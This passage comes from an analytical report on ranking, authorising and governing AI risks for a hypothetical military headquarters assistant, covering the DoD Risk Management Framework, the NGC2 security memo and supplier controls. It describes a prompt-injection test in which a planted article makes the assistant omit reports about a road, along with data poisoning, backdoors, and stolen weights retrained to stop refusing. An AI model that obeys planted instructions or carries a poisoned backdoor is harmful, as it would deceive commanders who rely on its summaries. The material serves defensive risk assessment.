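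The study extends the best-worst method, which the decision scientist Jafar Rezaei published in 2015. An expert first picks the most and least important items on a list. (For risks, the "best" item is the one that worries the expert most.) The expert then rates, usually on a scale from 1 to 9, how many times more important the top item is than each of the others, and how many times more important each of the others is than the bottom item. For eight risks this takes 13 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 28.

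The next step is to find weights that fit the answers. Let w(j) be the weight of risk j, b(j) the expert's score for the top risk against j, and c(j) the score for j against the bottom risk. The problem is then:

> Minimise ξ, subject to
>
> |w(top) / w(j) − b(j)| ≤ ξ and |w(j) / w(bottom) − c(j)| ≤ ξ for every risk j,
>
> where all the weights are positive and add up to 1.

The quantity ξ is the largest gap between any ratio the expert gave and the matching ratio of the weights. A computer looks for the weights that make this gap as small as possible.

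In an invented example, an officer compares three risks to the headquarters assistant: hostile action, weak human checking and errors in the model's output. The officer considers hostile action the most important and output errors the least. Hostile action scores 2 against weak checking and 4 against output errors, weak checking scores 2 against output errors, and each risk scores 1 against itself. Weights in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1 fit all these scores exactly, so ξ is zero. The weights must add up to 1, so they are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, or about 57%, 29% and 14%.

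The weights can fit all the officer's answers because the answers are consistent. If hostile action is twice as important as weak checking, and weak checking is twice as important as output errors, then hostile action has to be four times as important as output errors. Suppose the officer had said that weak checking was three times as important as output errors. Hostile action would then have to be six times as important as output errors, not four, and no set of weights could satisfy all the answers. The best compromise would be about 54%, 33% and 13%, with ξ at about 0.35. The ranking would stay the same, but the analyst would have a reason to ask the officer which answer was wrong.

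A low ξ is a sign that respondents answered carefully, but it doesn't show that their answers are correct. For example, an officer who has never heard of prompt injection can rank it last and still be perfectly consistent.

The Turkish study adds spherical fuzzy Z-numbers. A spherical fuzzy number replaces a single score, such as 4, with three numbers between 0 and 1: how far the expert agrees with a statement, how far the expert disagrees, and how much the expert hesitates. The squares of the three cannot add up to more than 1. An officer asked whether hostile action matters much more than output errors might answer 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3, which gives 0.64 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.77. A Z-number adds a judgement of how reliable that answer is, so the analyst can give less influence to answers the officer was unsure of.

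Fuzzy numbers are a reasonable way to record ratings from people who are guessing about something new. A plain 4 from a network engineer with 20 years of experience looks the same as a plain 4 from someone who rushed through the questionnaire, and fuzzy numbers keep some of the difference. But they cannot supply knowledge that the panel lacks, so if every expert is confident and mistaken, the final weights will be wrong and show little uncertainty.

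The centre's summary of the study omits the list of criteria, the number of experts and the weights, all of which are very important for interpreting the ranking. Security could have come first with 60% of the weight or with 21%, and the study could have consulted 30 experts or four. The summary also calls the lower-ranked problems both "less critical" and manageable, which are different claims. A severe risk can be manageable because a good control exists for it, but a planner who has not yet installed that control should not move the risk down the list.

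### The same threats in a different order

Suomalainen and colleagues at the Finnish research centre VTT and Aalto University scored one set of threats in several ways, so their results show how much the choice of measure matters. They studied portable mobile networks that police and rescue services can set up where normal coverage fails. These networks are civilian, but they share some problems with a field headquarters, such as broken links and no administrator on site.

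The researchers assembled a panel of 11 experts in networks, cybersecurity and business, and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously and can revise their answers after seeing the group's results. In the first round, the panel imagined an operation to fight a wildfire and listed what could go wrong. In the second, the experts scored the threats from 1 to 5. In the third, they saw the average scores and could revise their own. The researchers stopped after the third round, although the panel had not reached full consensus.

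They also gave each threat a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard. The scores for four of the threats were:

| Threat | CVSS severity | How hard to carry out (panel) | How hard to detect (panel) | Impact (panel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 7.5 | 2.43 | 1.86 | 3.57 |
| Misconfiguration and insider attacks | 6.5 | 2.29 | 4.00 | 4.14 |
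| AI poisoning | 5.5 | 3.86 | 4.14 | 4.14 |
| Evasion of AI-based threat detection | 4.4 | 3.57 | 4.14 | 4.14 |

Denial of service ranks well above AI poisoning by CVSS but below it by the panel's impact scores. Both rankings are valid because the scores measure different things. The CVSS base score describes a weakness in general, whatever the system is for, and is considerably higher when an attack is easy to carry out. The panel's impact score measures the damage to one particular operation if the attack succeeds.

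Reversing the panel's difficulty scores, so that easier attacks score higher, and multiplying them by impact produces yet another order. Misconfiguration and insider attacks come first with about 15.4, followed by denial of service (12.7), evasion (10.1) and poisoning (8.9). A headquarters that followed this list would check its staff accounts before its training data, which seems sensible, although the multiplication has the same weakness as any risk matrix.

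Suomalainen and colleagues also used DREAD, a scheme developed at Microsoft that scores an attack from 0 to 10 on each of damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The average of the five scores is 6.6 for denial of service and 3.6 for poisoning. But in their version, a high discoverability score means that the attack is easy to notice, so averaging makes a hidden attack look less dangerous. Reversing that scale makes the averages nearly equal, at 5.4 for denial of service and 5.2 for poisoning.

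Commanders should rank a threat higher if it is harder to detect. If the AI assistant that summarizes reports for the morning briefing goes down overnight, the staff will notice that the summary is missing and can telephone the units. But if someone has poisoned the model so that it leaves out one kind of vehicle, the briefing will go ahead as usual because the summary looks complete.

The panel's averages are also less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. Averages such as 3.57 and 4.14 can come from seven whole-number answers but not from 11, so apparently only seven of the experts scored these threats in the final round. If so, the impact scores for denial of service and poisoning differ by only four points in total, and the two threats would have tied if four experts had each changed one answer by one point.

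The scores also need adjusting for war. The panel gave AI models that leak an organisation's secrets an impact of 3.29, the lowest of any threat in the table. That may be right for a fire service, which rarely faces an opponent who could use its plans, but a division whose route leaks may drive into an ambush.

### Overlapping categories

Among the threats to tactical operations, the panel gave its highest impact score, 4.86, to "spoofed or prevented situational awareness", meaning that users get a false picture of events or none at all. This is the result of an attack, and an attacker could cause it through several other threats on the list, including poisoning. The categories in the Turkish study overlap in the same way. When a planted instruction makes the assistant drop the refugees from the summary, an expert could classify the problem as a security threat, based on its cause, or as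 a bad output, based on its effect.

The ranking can depend on how each risk is classified. The officer in the earlier example gave 4/7 of the weight to hostile action, 2/7 to weak checking and 1/7 to output errors. If half of the weight on hostile action reflects concern about prompt injection, a colleague who has the same view of the dangers but counts prompt injection as an output error, because it shows up in the output, would move 2/7 of the weight to that heading. Output errors would then go from last to first with 3/7, and hostile action and weak checking would have 2/7 each.

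Splitting a category has a similar effect. If the first officer's list had four separate lines for hostile action, with equal weights of 1/7, weak human checking would rank first. A broad heading like "security and threats" is more likely to rank above narrow ones because it combines the weight of everything under it.

There are also good reasons to doubt that output problems belong near the bottom of the ranking. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can mislead users by confidently presenting wrong information and inventing justifications for it. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that failures in decision support could lead to misidentified targets even when a person is formally in control. The strike on the school in Minab, which a preliminary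 assessment traced to outdated maps, did not require an intruder. These arguments and a single case do not prove that output errors outrank security risks, but they make it unwise to postpone work on output errors because of a ranking whose weights the centre's summary omits.

The staff responsible for the headquarters assistant can avoid much of the overlap by ranking complete chains of events instead of categories. In one chain, the enemy might publish an article with a planted instruction, the transfer system copies the article, the model drops the reports about the eastern road, the intelligence officer does not notice, and the commander sends a convoy down that road. Another chain might begin with a six-hour-old unit report and end with the same convoy on the same road. Each chain has one outcome to score, and the staff can see where two chains share a step. In both of these chains,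 the intelligence officer edits the draft, so improving that step would lower both risks.

The staff can also test the ranking before they act on it, by changing each score by a point and checking whether the order changes. The engineer should spend the first week on a chain that stays near the top whatever they change. If two chains keep swapping places, their scores are too close to rank one above the other, and the staff may as well start with the one that is easier to fix.

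## Choosing security controls and authorising the system

Once the staff have put the chains of events in order, they can choose safeguards, and somebody must then accept the remaining risk. US forces do both through the Risk Management Framework (RMF), a seven-step procedure from the standards agency NIST that the DoD applies to all its systems. Most of the procedure is paperwork, but it requires a named official to sign for the remaining risk, and that official cannot easily claim later not to have been told about it.

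### The seven steps

1. Prepare. The system's owner establishes what the system is for, what information it handles and who answers for each part. The threat model and the ranking supply much of this.
2. Categorise. The owner rates the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Low means limited harm, moderate means serious harm, and high means severe or catastrophic harm.
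3. Select. The ratings lead to a baseline, a standard set of controls from a NIST catalogue with more than a thousand entries. The owner then tailors the set, adding some controls and dropping others.
4. Implement. Engineers install the controls and record how each one works.
5. Assess. An assessor checks whether the controls work and writes down any that do not.
6. Authorise. The authorising official reads the file and decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. If it is, the official grants an authority to operate (ATO).
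7. Monitor. The staff watch for changes, repeat the checks and report back to the official.

Tailoring is probably the easiest step to abuse, because an owner in a hurry can declare an inconvenient control irrelevant. In its July 2025 guide to AI security, the DoD tells owners to record each departure from the baseline in the security plan, where the authorising official can see it. Owners may not skip steps or accept "unmanageable" risks, though the guide does not define "unmanageable".

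### One file for the server and the model

The servers, accounts and network links in an AI system resemble those of any other military system and may stay much the same for years. The model, however, may change every few months, and an ordinary security scan reveals little about how it behaves. The DoD guide therefore handles the model separately from this infrastructure.

The infrastructure layer goes through all seven steps and needs an ATO. A team examines the model, which doesn't need its own ATO, through a shorter procedure called Assess Only and adds the results to the infrastructure layer's file. These results include where the model came from, how its makers trained it, what the scans found, how it performed in tests and what software it contains. The authorising official then makes one decision about the whole system.

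This saves work, because the same model may run in a commercial cloud, on a server in a tent or on a small computer in a vehicle. The model can also inherit controls from its surroundings. If only people with a military smart card can log in to the server, the model does not need a separate login. But securing the server does not stop the model from misreading a report.

Engineers first scan the servers and applications and repair any serious flaws they find. Because repairs can change how the model runs, data scientists test the model again after any repair. If the engineers cannot repair a serious flaw, the authorising official must either refuse to authorise the system or justify its use in writing.

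Putting a new model into an authorised system usually requires no new authorisation, although the authorising official can demand one. This can save a lot of time, especially now that the Pentagon wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their release. It is also a weak point in the procedure, because a model that omits more lines from the morning summary than its predecessor could still pass the cybersecurity team's required check for unacceptable cybersecurity risk.

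The guide is advice on how to apply binding rules, which DoD organisations may meet in other ways. It is not retroactive, but the DoD wants owners of systems already in use to apply it when they upgrade and during annual reviews. An older system can therefore run for a while before anyone compares it with the AI tables.

### Authorising the headquarters assistant

For the hypothetical headquarters assistant, the staff might rate confidentiality and integrity high, because an enemy who reads the summary learns where the division is weak, and one who alters it can send a convoy into an ambush. They might rate availability moderate, because a missing summary is irritating but seldom disastrous.

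The integrity rating measures the harm that would result if the safeguards failed. The intelligence officer who edits the draft is one of those safeguards, so it would be a mistake to lower the rating because of the officer's edits.

National security systems keep the three ratings separate, whereas civilian agencies apply the highest of the three to the whole system. The assistant therefore gets strict protection against theft and tampering without the expensive backup equipment that a high availability rating would require. The staff should revisit the ratings once the assistant is running. The DoD recommends reviewing a system's outputs at least at every reauthorisation, because a summary can be more sensitive than any of the reports behind it.

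The full baseline would run to hundreds of controls. Four of them, with their catalogue codes, are enough to show how a control answers a threat and where it stops:

| Control | Threat | What the staff do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-6) | Leaked reports, or a stolen maintenance account | Limit each officer to the reports the job requires, and let the supplier's technician restart the server but not read the summaries | An officer entitled to see the plan passes it on |
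| Provenance (SR-4) | Data poisoning | Record who built the model, where its fine-tuning data came from and who labelled it | The developer collected poisoned public text without knowing |
| Integrity checks (SI-7) | An intruder who replaces the model or edits the finished summary | Compute a digital fingerprint of each file and compare it later with the original | The file was already wrong when the staff took the fingerprint |
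| Audit review (AU-6) | An intruder or insider who looks through the reports | Read the logs each morning to see who opened or changed what | The intruder finishes before morning |

The last weakness is serious because checking the logs daily might reveal an intruder too late. The Zero Energy test showed that an intruder may need less than a day.

The DoD guide's table of priorities for deployed systems includes least privilege but omits provenance, integrity checks and audit review. The guide lists provenance under design and purchase, and the other two under development. The standard baseline should restore the missing controls, but a headquarters that buys a finished model and goes straight to the deployment table could miss them.

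None of the four controls stops prompt injection. The deployment table includes input validation (SI-10), which in ordinary software rejects errors such as a word typed where a date should be, but it would let a planted instruction through. Suppose the assessor publishes a test article containing an instruction to leave out every report about the eastern road. The transfer system copies the article, and the assistant follows the instruction. The engineers then write a filter that catches that sentence, but the assistant follows the instruction again once the assessor rewords it.

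This fault goes into a plan of action and milestones, the running list of known faults that every system's owner keeps. The entry describes the fault, names the person responsible, and gives the next steps and their dates. The engineers can promise better filters by March but cannot give a date for a complete fix.

The authorising official could refuse the system, approve it, or grant an ATO with conditions. The DoD prescribes conditions for systems that have skipped steps or lack enough evidence, and conditions are also reasonable for a system with a known fault that has no fix. Here the official approves the assistant for six months, provided that it never reads open-source text and unit reports in the same run. The open-source material goes on a separate, clearly labelled page.

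A planted article can then spoil only the open-source page. However, the commander loses the assistant's ability to link a social media post and a patrol report that describe the same column of vehicles. The fault stays on the list, and the staff must go back to the official before merging the material again. The danger is that six uneventful months will make everyone complacent, and the official will extend the permission without asking what the engineers have done since.

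### Reusing evidence and keeping permission current

If a second division wants the same assistant, its authorising official can accept the first division's evidence instead of repeating every test, which the DoD calls reciprocity. A scan of servers in Colorado is just as informative about identical servers in Korea, but a test on reports from a desert exercise reveals less about how the assistant will handle reports from a crowded coast. The DoD expects the second official to review the tests and documents against the new use, which is possible only if the first office hands over the whole file, including unfavourable results.

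Officials have traditionally decided whether to grant an authorisation to operate (ATO) about every three years, but software may change every week. Under continuous authorisation, the official instead approves how a team builds and monitors its system. The permission stays in force as long as the measurements from that monitoring stay within agreed limits.

The U.S. Army's *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (2024) requires a system to have an ordinary authority to operate (ATO) and to have reached the monitoring step before it can receive a continuous ATO. Its developers must use a certified pipeline, an automated series of builds and tests that every change passes through. The owner must collect the security logs and display them against thresholds that the authorising official has approved.

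Continuous authorisation suits ordinary security faults well, because a dashboard can count failed logins, missing updates and unexplained connections. Counting the refugees left out of a summary would be difficult, because the software would need a reference for what the summary should have contained. In July 2025 the DoD had not yet defined what an AI system must do to qualify for continuous authorisation. If the thresholds cover only security, the dashboard could show no problem while the summaries got worse.

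In September 2025 the Department of War announced a successor to the RMF, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. It has five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operations) and is meant to replace static checklists with automated, continuous checks. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reported that the first release was only a two-page outline and a graphic, and that a government shutdown had delayed the implementation plan.

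The construct may mostly require a change of habit. In GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense*, Shery Thomas, an IT officer at Navy Installations Command, says the biggest hurdle is getting people to stop thinking in three-year approvals. The construct keeps ATOs, reciprocity and inherited controls, and one of its ten tenets calls for better training of RMF practitioners. The assistant's owner will still need to rate the harm, choose controls and find someone to accept the remaining risk.

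### Who answers for accuracy

The biggest gap in the DoD guide is that it deliberately sets no standard for how well an AI system must perform. It refers readers instead to a separate toolkit on responsible AI and to each organisation's own plans. It also states that authorising officials are not responsible for model performance, although performance figures should inform their decisions. An official could therefore follow the guide and approve an assistant that has an excellent security file but omits one in ten reports about civilians.

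There is a fair argument for dividing the work this way, since a network security specialist has no particular ability to judge an intelligence summary. But then somebody else has to judge it and have the power to say no. The guide requires testers to keep performance "within accepted parameters" without naming the person who accepts them.

A newer instruction, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), narrows the gap. It has been in force since 8 September 2026 and covers software across the department. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that each DoD organisation must now set risk requirements for every AI-enabled capability, verify before deployment that it meets its performance benchmarks, and keep measuring afterwards. This makes each organisation responsible for accuracy but still lets it choose the benchmark,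 and an organisation keen to field a system may choose an easy one.

The instruction also covers AI-written code. Developers must treat such code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a function that matters for security or safety. If the assistant's supplier uses a language model to improve the filter for planted instructions, an engineer must read and approve the new code before the supplier adds it.

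Staff from the DoD's AI office, with colleagues from MITRE and Johns Hopkins University, propose a more thorough answer in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Under this framework, developers must defend the claim that, within its defined scope, the system will do what its users need without unacceptable risk for as long as it is in service. They break this claim into smaller ones, gather evidence for each, and write out the argument that connects the evidence to the main claim.

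For the assistant, one smaller claim might be that the draft mentions every report of civilians on a supply route. The evidence could include a trial on 300 past nights for which officers already know the right answer, the intelligence officer's corrections each morning, and the results of the planted-article test. That test would be strong evidence against the claim, because the assistant omitted a whole road. A reviewer working through a list of controls might never have connected the test result to the risk of missing such reports.

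Kapusta and colleagues want to bring together reviews that separate offices usually carry out. In their example, penetration testers look for familiar software flaws in a robot, and a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both are satisfied, but neither has checked whether a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously.

Their process has three phases: preparing the claims and a plan, establishing assurance through repeated tests and improvements, and maintaining that assurance in service. Any major change or unexpected risk triggers a reassessment of the system. Reassessment would catch the replacement model that passes its cybersecurity check but writes worse summaries.

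However, the framework would not close the accuracy gap by itself. Kapusta and colleagues do not prescribe a level of performance, a method of assessing risk or a division of responsibilities, and they acknowledge that practical use needs more detail. They also report no trial of the framework on a real system, so their expectation that it will speed up approval is untested.

Arguments of this kind can go wrong when the people making them want a particular answer. After an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. A claims-based file for an AI system needs a reviewer who is free to reject the claim, preferably someone outside the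 office that wants the system.

### British and NATO rules

Britain covers more of these questions in one document, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which its Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Part 1 is a directive, so the ministry's staff must follow it. It covers safety, security, law, ethics and reliability, and builds on five principles from 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.

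JSP 936 requires defence organisations to appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, who answer for putting the principles into practice. Project teams assess ethical risks early and refer the more serious ones upwards. A British team working on the headquarters assistant would therefore have to deal with both the missing refugees and the planted article under the same directive. This is a better starting point than the American split between security and performance. However, the directive does not set a limit on omissions, because it leaves each project to define what its system must achieve.

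NATO's policy is much more general. The alliance adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in July 2024. The principles are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Under the reliability principle, an AI application must have well-defined uses, and its owners must test its safety, security and robustness within those uses throughout its life. Governability includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

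The published strategy has no equivalent of the seven American steps, and it leaves certification to existing NATO and national procedures. The 2024 revision calls for an alliance-wide network for testing AI, which would help smaller members that cannot afford to run tests alone. Until that testing network exists, a NATO headquarters can meet the security rules more easily than it can show that its AI is reliable. For instance, the accreditation that allows the alliance's Maven system to run on the secret network is mainly evidence that the system meets the security rules.

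### The memo about NGC2

The best public example of an authorising official objecting comes from the U.S. Army's NGC2 programme. The Army awarded the prototype contract, worth about $100 million, to a team led by Anduril in July 2025. In *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, General James Rainey described a relationship with industry "built on shared purpose, speed, and trust". Anduril said it had a working prototype eight weeks after the award.

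On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer and the authorising official for the prototype, signed an internal memo about it. According to *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, Chiulli found that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need. The system kept no log of what users did, and it ran third-party applications that the Army had never assessed for security.

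The access and logging faults were worse together than either would have been alone. A clerk could have opened the artillery plan, and nobody could have found out afterwards. An intruder who stole the clerk's password could have done the same. Chiulli concluded that an enemy might well gain lasting access without being detected, and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk".

One application had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Scanners often report weaknesses that an attacker could never reach, so 200 unassessed findings may include two serious flaws or fifty. The more basic problem was that soldiers had the applications before anyone had worked out how many of the flaws were serious. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*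 that Chiulli also criticised a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

The prototype's first field test took place on 16 September, eleven days after the memo, while the argument was still going on. Soldiers fired howitzers at Fort Carson. Anduril later counted 26 live-fire missions.

After the memo reached the press in early October, Anduril called it an outdated snapshot of problems that the team had already dealt with. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, presented the memo as part of the normal work of finding and fixing faults (also summarised in Collins, 2025). According to The Sunday Guardian, Garciga said that many of the faults had taken only days or weeks to fix and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities.

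These replies do not contradict the memo. A fault could have existed in early September and been fixed by October. Palantir's reply was about its own product, while Chiulli's complaint was about the combined platform and the other companies' applications on it. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, accused the leakers of bad faith, but he also gave the most revealing explanation. In Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time*, he said that the team had simply turned on existing features of its Lattice software that the first prototype had not used.

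If so, the repair was easy because the features already existed and only one division was using the system. It also means the Army received a command system with basic protections switched off. Least privilege and logging are among the oldest controls in the catalogue, and adding them required no AI research.

Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, objected to the way Chiulli had raised the faults. He said that writing a memo "is not how we're going to do business" and that pulling the right people into a conversation would have been easy. Talking is faster, and Chiulli could have done both, but the RMF depends on written records. An official at another division who wants to reuse the evidence needs a written record, as does the person who takes over the job next year. If officials learn that a blunt memo brings a public rebuke, they may write shorter and less useful records. The episode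 does not seem to have ended Chiulli's career, since the U.S. Army now lists him as its acting chief information officer.

Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding* reports that the final defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2026 held back half of the NGC2 programme's money until the Army explained its plans for buying, testing, integrating and fielding the system.

By the desert exercise of July 2026, when the platform had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, the Army described a very different routine. Joe Welch, who oversees the Army's command-and-control programmes, said in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* that every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers can use it. Security teams keep scanning the software while it is in use, and Army Cyber Command has run its own assessments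 alongside the field tests.

During recent testing, monitoring tools detected one application behaving oddly and automatically isolated it while investigators looked for signs of a break-in. Axios does not report what they found. Even if it was a false alarm, the response would show that monitoring has clearly improved since September 2025, when the system could not record what its users were doing.

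The exercise also revealed a security control that was sound in principle but did not work in a moving vehicle. An earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves. Commanders had the vendors replace this with a single login and further checks in the background. Soldiers who cannot get past a login screen will share a tablet that is already unlocked, which makes the access rules ineffective.

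On 29 July the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to scale and that I Corps headquarters would get it next. The month before, the Army had chosen Anduril to lead the common data layer, under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that soldiers liked the live location tracking and some of the AI tools, but that connections dropped fairly often and some applications did not show all the data soldiers needed. Officials said that weak hardware and redundant applications might be dropped, but did not name any.

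The security evidence behind that decision comes mostly from statements by the Army and its suppliers. GAO's August audit, *Army Modernization* (2026), cited an official evaluation of an early 2026 field test, which left a review of the system's vulnerabilities to future tests. GAO's own recommendations concerned schedule and cost, so the audit does not establish whether the 2025 repairs still work.

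The case still supports looking for faults early. Chiulli raised the faults about two months after the contract, when fixing many of them took days or weeks and affected one division. If all the divisions and corps that the Army plans to equip had the system, the same access fault would expose far more plans to anyone with a stolen password, and every repair would have to reach thousands of machines, some in vehicles with poor connections.

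I Corps can reuse much of the evidence from the first two divisions, which should save months. Its authorising official should ask for the September memo and the later test results, and check the delivered equipment for each fault the memo lists.

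## Checking suppliers and limiting dependence on them

Even if every fault in the September memo were repaired, I Corps could still know little about the companies behind its equipment. The hypothetical headquarters assistant depends on one company that developed the language model, another that fine-tuned it on military reports, a third that runs the servers and a fourth that made the chips. Somebody could tamper with one of these parts before it reaches the division, and a spy could steal the model from its developer. The developer could also change the model, restrict what the division does with it, or stop supplying it.

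These risks need separate checks. Even if the army has a genuine, unaltered copy of the model, it loses the right to use it if the licence ends halfway through an exercise. A supplier who would never cut off the army may still employ someone who steals.

### Tampered parts

To detect tampering, the staff have to know what is in the system and where it came from. Suppose a contractor's employees labelled 20,000 old reports to fine-tune the assistant, and one employee turns out to work for a foreign intelligence service. If a provenance record names who labelled each report, engineers can remove the 1,500 that employee labelled and retrain the model, instead of having to discard all 20,000.

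A bill of materials lists a product's components and their versions. For ordinary software it names the libraries, the ready-made pieces of code that most programs contain. For an AI system it should also name the original model, the fine-tuning data and the program that runs the model. When researchers announce a flaw in a library, the staff can check the list in minutes to see whether the assistant uses it. The list doesn't show whether a component is safe, and it goes out of date at the next update unless somebody produces a new one.

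The developer signs a file's digital fingerprint with a secret key so that staff can check that the file has not been altered. Staff should compare the delivered file's fingerprint with the signed one before opening the file, because some model formats can carry program code that runs as soon as someone loads them. Many servers can similarly check their start-up software against a signed version each time they switch on.

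None of these checks would reveal a backdoor that came from data poisoning, because the developer would sign the poisoned model in good faith.

### Stolen models

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. An enemy who steals them can practice attacks on the model in private and train it to stop refusing requests. The developer can't block the enemy's access, because the enemy doesn't need an account. The division's assistant would keep working normally, so the division won't learn of the theft unless the developer notices it and tells them.

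Developers can encrypt a model's stored weights, let very few employees copy them and require a second person to approve each copy. They can also limit how fast data leaves their servers. Sending one terabyte of weights over a connection capped at 10 megabits per second would take more than nine days, which gives a security team time to notice. Encryption helps less while the model is running because the processor needs the weights in readable form, but some newer chips can shield them from the rest of the server.

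The military's own copies of the model need the same care. A division that puts the model on a server in a vehicle creates another place to steal it from, and the enemy may capture the vehicle. If the server's files are encrypted and the crew carries the key separately, an enemy who captures the server after it loses power can't read them without the key.

Even when a model's weights are secure, an attacker can train a copy on the model's answers, a form of model extraction called distillation. The developer has to look for signs of distillation in its customers' accounts.

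### Changes, limits and withdrawal

A supplier's power over a model depends largely on where the model runs. If it runs in the supplier's cloud, the supplier can replace it overnight or block the division's account. A copy on military servers keeps working even if the supplier goes bankrupt. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes such an arrangement for Anthropic's Claude. Once Claude is on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before use.

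The supplier can still influence how the customer uses the copy in two ways. The licence may forbid certain uses, but this restriction relies on the customer's promise and has no effect on the software. The model may also have been trained to refuse certain requests, and the copy retains that training.

A change notice is a contract term that requires the supplier to announce a new version, describe what has changed and keep the old version available for a while. The assistant's staff could then run both versions on the same 300 past nights and compare what each leaves out. The notice helps only if they have time to do this.

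The staff also need a backup model ready to use, which takes more than a contract with a second company. Someone has to install the model, get it added to the authorisation file and rewrite the assistant's instructions, since wording that suits one model may work badly with another. The surest way to test the backup is to produce the real morning summary with it, perhaps once a month.

| How the division gets the model | Tampering | Theft | Change or withdrawal |
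|---|---|---|---|
| Service in the supplier's cloud | The division relies on the supplier's checks | No military copy for an enemy to capture | The supplier can change the model or cut it off |
| Closed model on military servers | The staff can check and test their copy | Every server is another place to steal it from | The copy keeps working, but only the supplier can improve it |
| Open-weight model on military servers | The staff can also examine and modify it | The enemy can simply download it | Nobody can remotely withdraw the copy |

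### American rules on suppliers

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the defence act that became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI that the DoD buys. The framework has to cover insider threats, counterfeit parts, data poisoning, tampering, theft, monitoring and incident reports. It will apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host any of this AI, including its weights, training data and source code. Protection should be strictest for the most capable systems, at a level similar to that of national security systems.

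The section itself places no obligations on suppliers. The DoD must first write the framework and then add it to its purchasing rules, and Congress also told it to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Ferraro (2026) points out in *CMMC For AI?* that neither step has a deadline, and that only a progress report was due, on 16 June 2026. The framework is meant to extend the DoD's existing cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors, which began with the defence act for fiscal 2020 and was not final until the autumn of 2025.

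Section 1513 does not mention suppliers who restrict or withdraw a service. President Trump addressed them on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), usually called Memorandum 11. It requires national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the forces depend on. The agencies must also ensure that no one can materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

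Contract clauses alone can't fully achieve this. A clause may forbid a cloud provider to switch off a model, but the provider is still able to do it. Taken literally, the memorandum favours keeping copies on government servers, but running those copies takes computing power that is scarce on classified networks.

Memorandum 11 also directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, this means companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, though the memorandum doesn't explicitly mention usage limits. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year. The memorandum also gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to draft baseline security practices and set up partnerships with willing AI companies to guard against theft and distillation. The partnerships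 may include joint red teaming and help with vetting employees.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, criticise the memorandum for providing no money for assurance and naming no office to run it. They are right about the money. The memorandum does assign named officials, including the Secretary of War and the director of the National Security Agency, to draft security practices and test methods, but it puts nobody in overall charge. Kane and Chaudhry also say the memorandum requires new models to be deployed within a month, but that requirement comes from a Pentagon strategy of January 2026.

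Neither section 1513 nor Memorandum 11 sets a time limit for a supplier to report a break-in. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed one on 29 September in bill S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that suppliers would have 72 hours to tell the DoD about anything that poses an acute national security risk. The Secretary would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees. Suppliers would also have to report known or suspected security incidents and describe how they vet staff, control access and protect model weights. They would have to recertify all this at least every 90 days.

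The bill covers companies with at least $100 million in DoD contracts for AI if they spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. The small firm that labels the assistant's fine-tuning data would probably fall outside it. The 72 hours allowed for a report are also long, since an intruder may need less than a day, as in the Zero Energy test. A report would be more useful after the theft of a model, which the enemy can exploit for months. The bill is still a proposal, which the Senate referred to its Armed Services Committee.

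### The Pentagon and Anthropic

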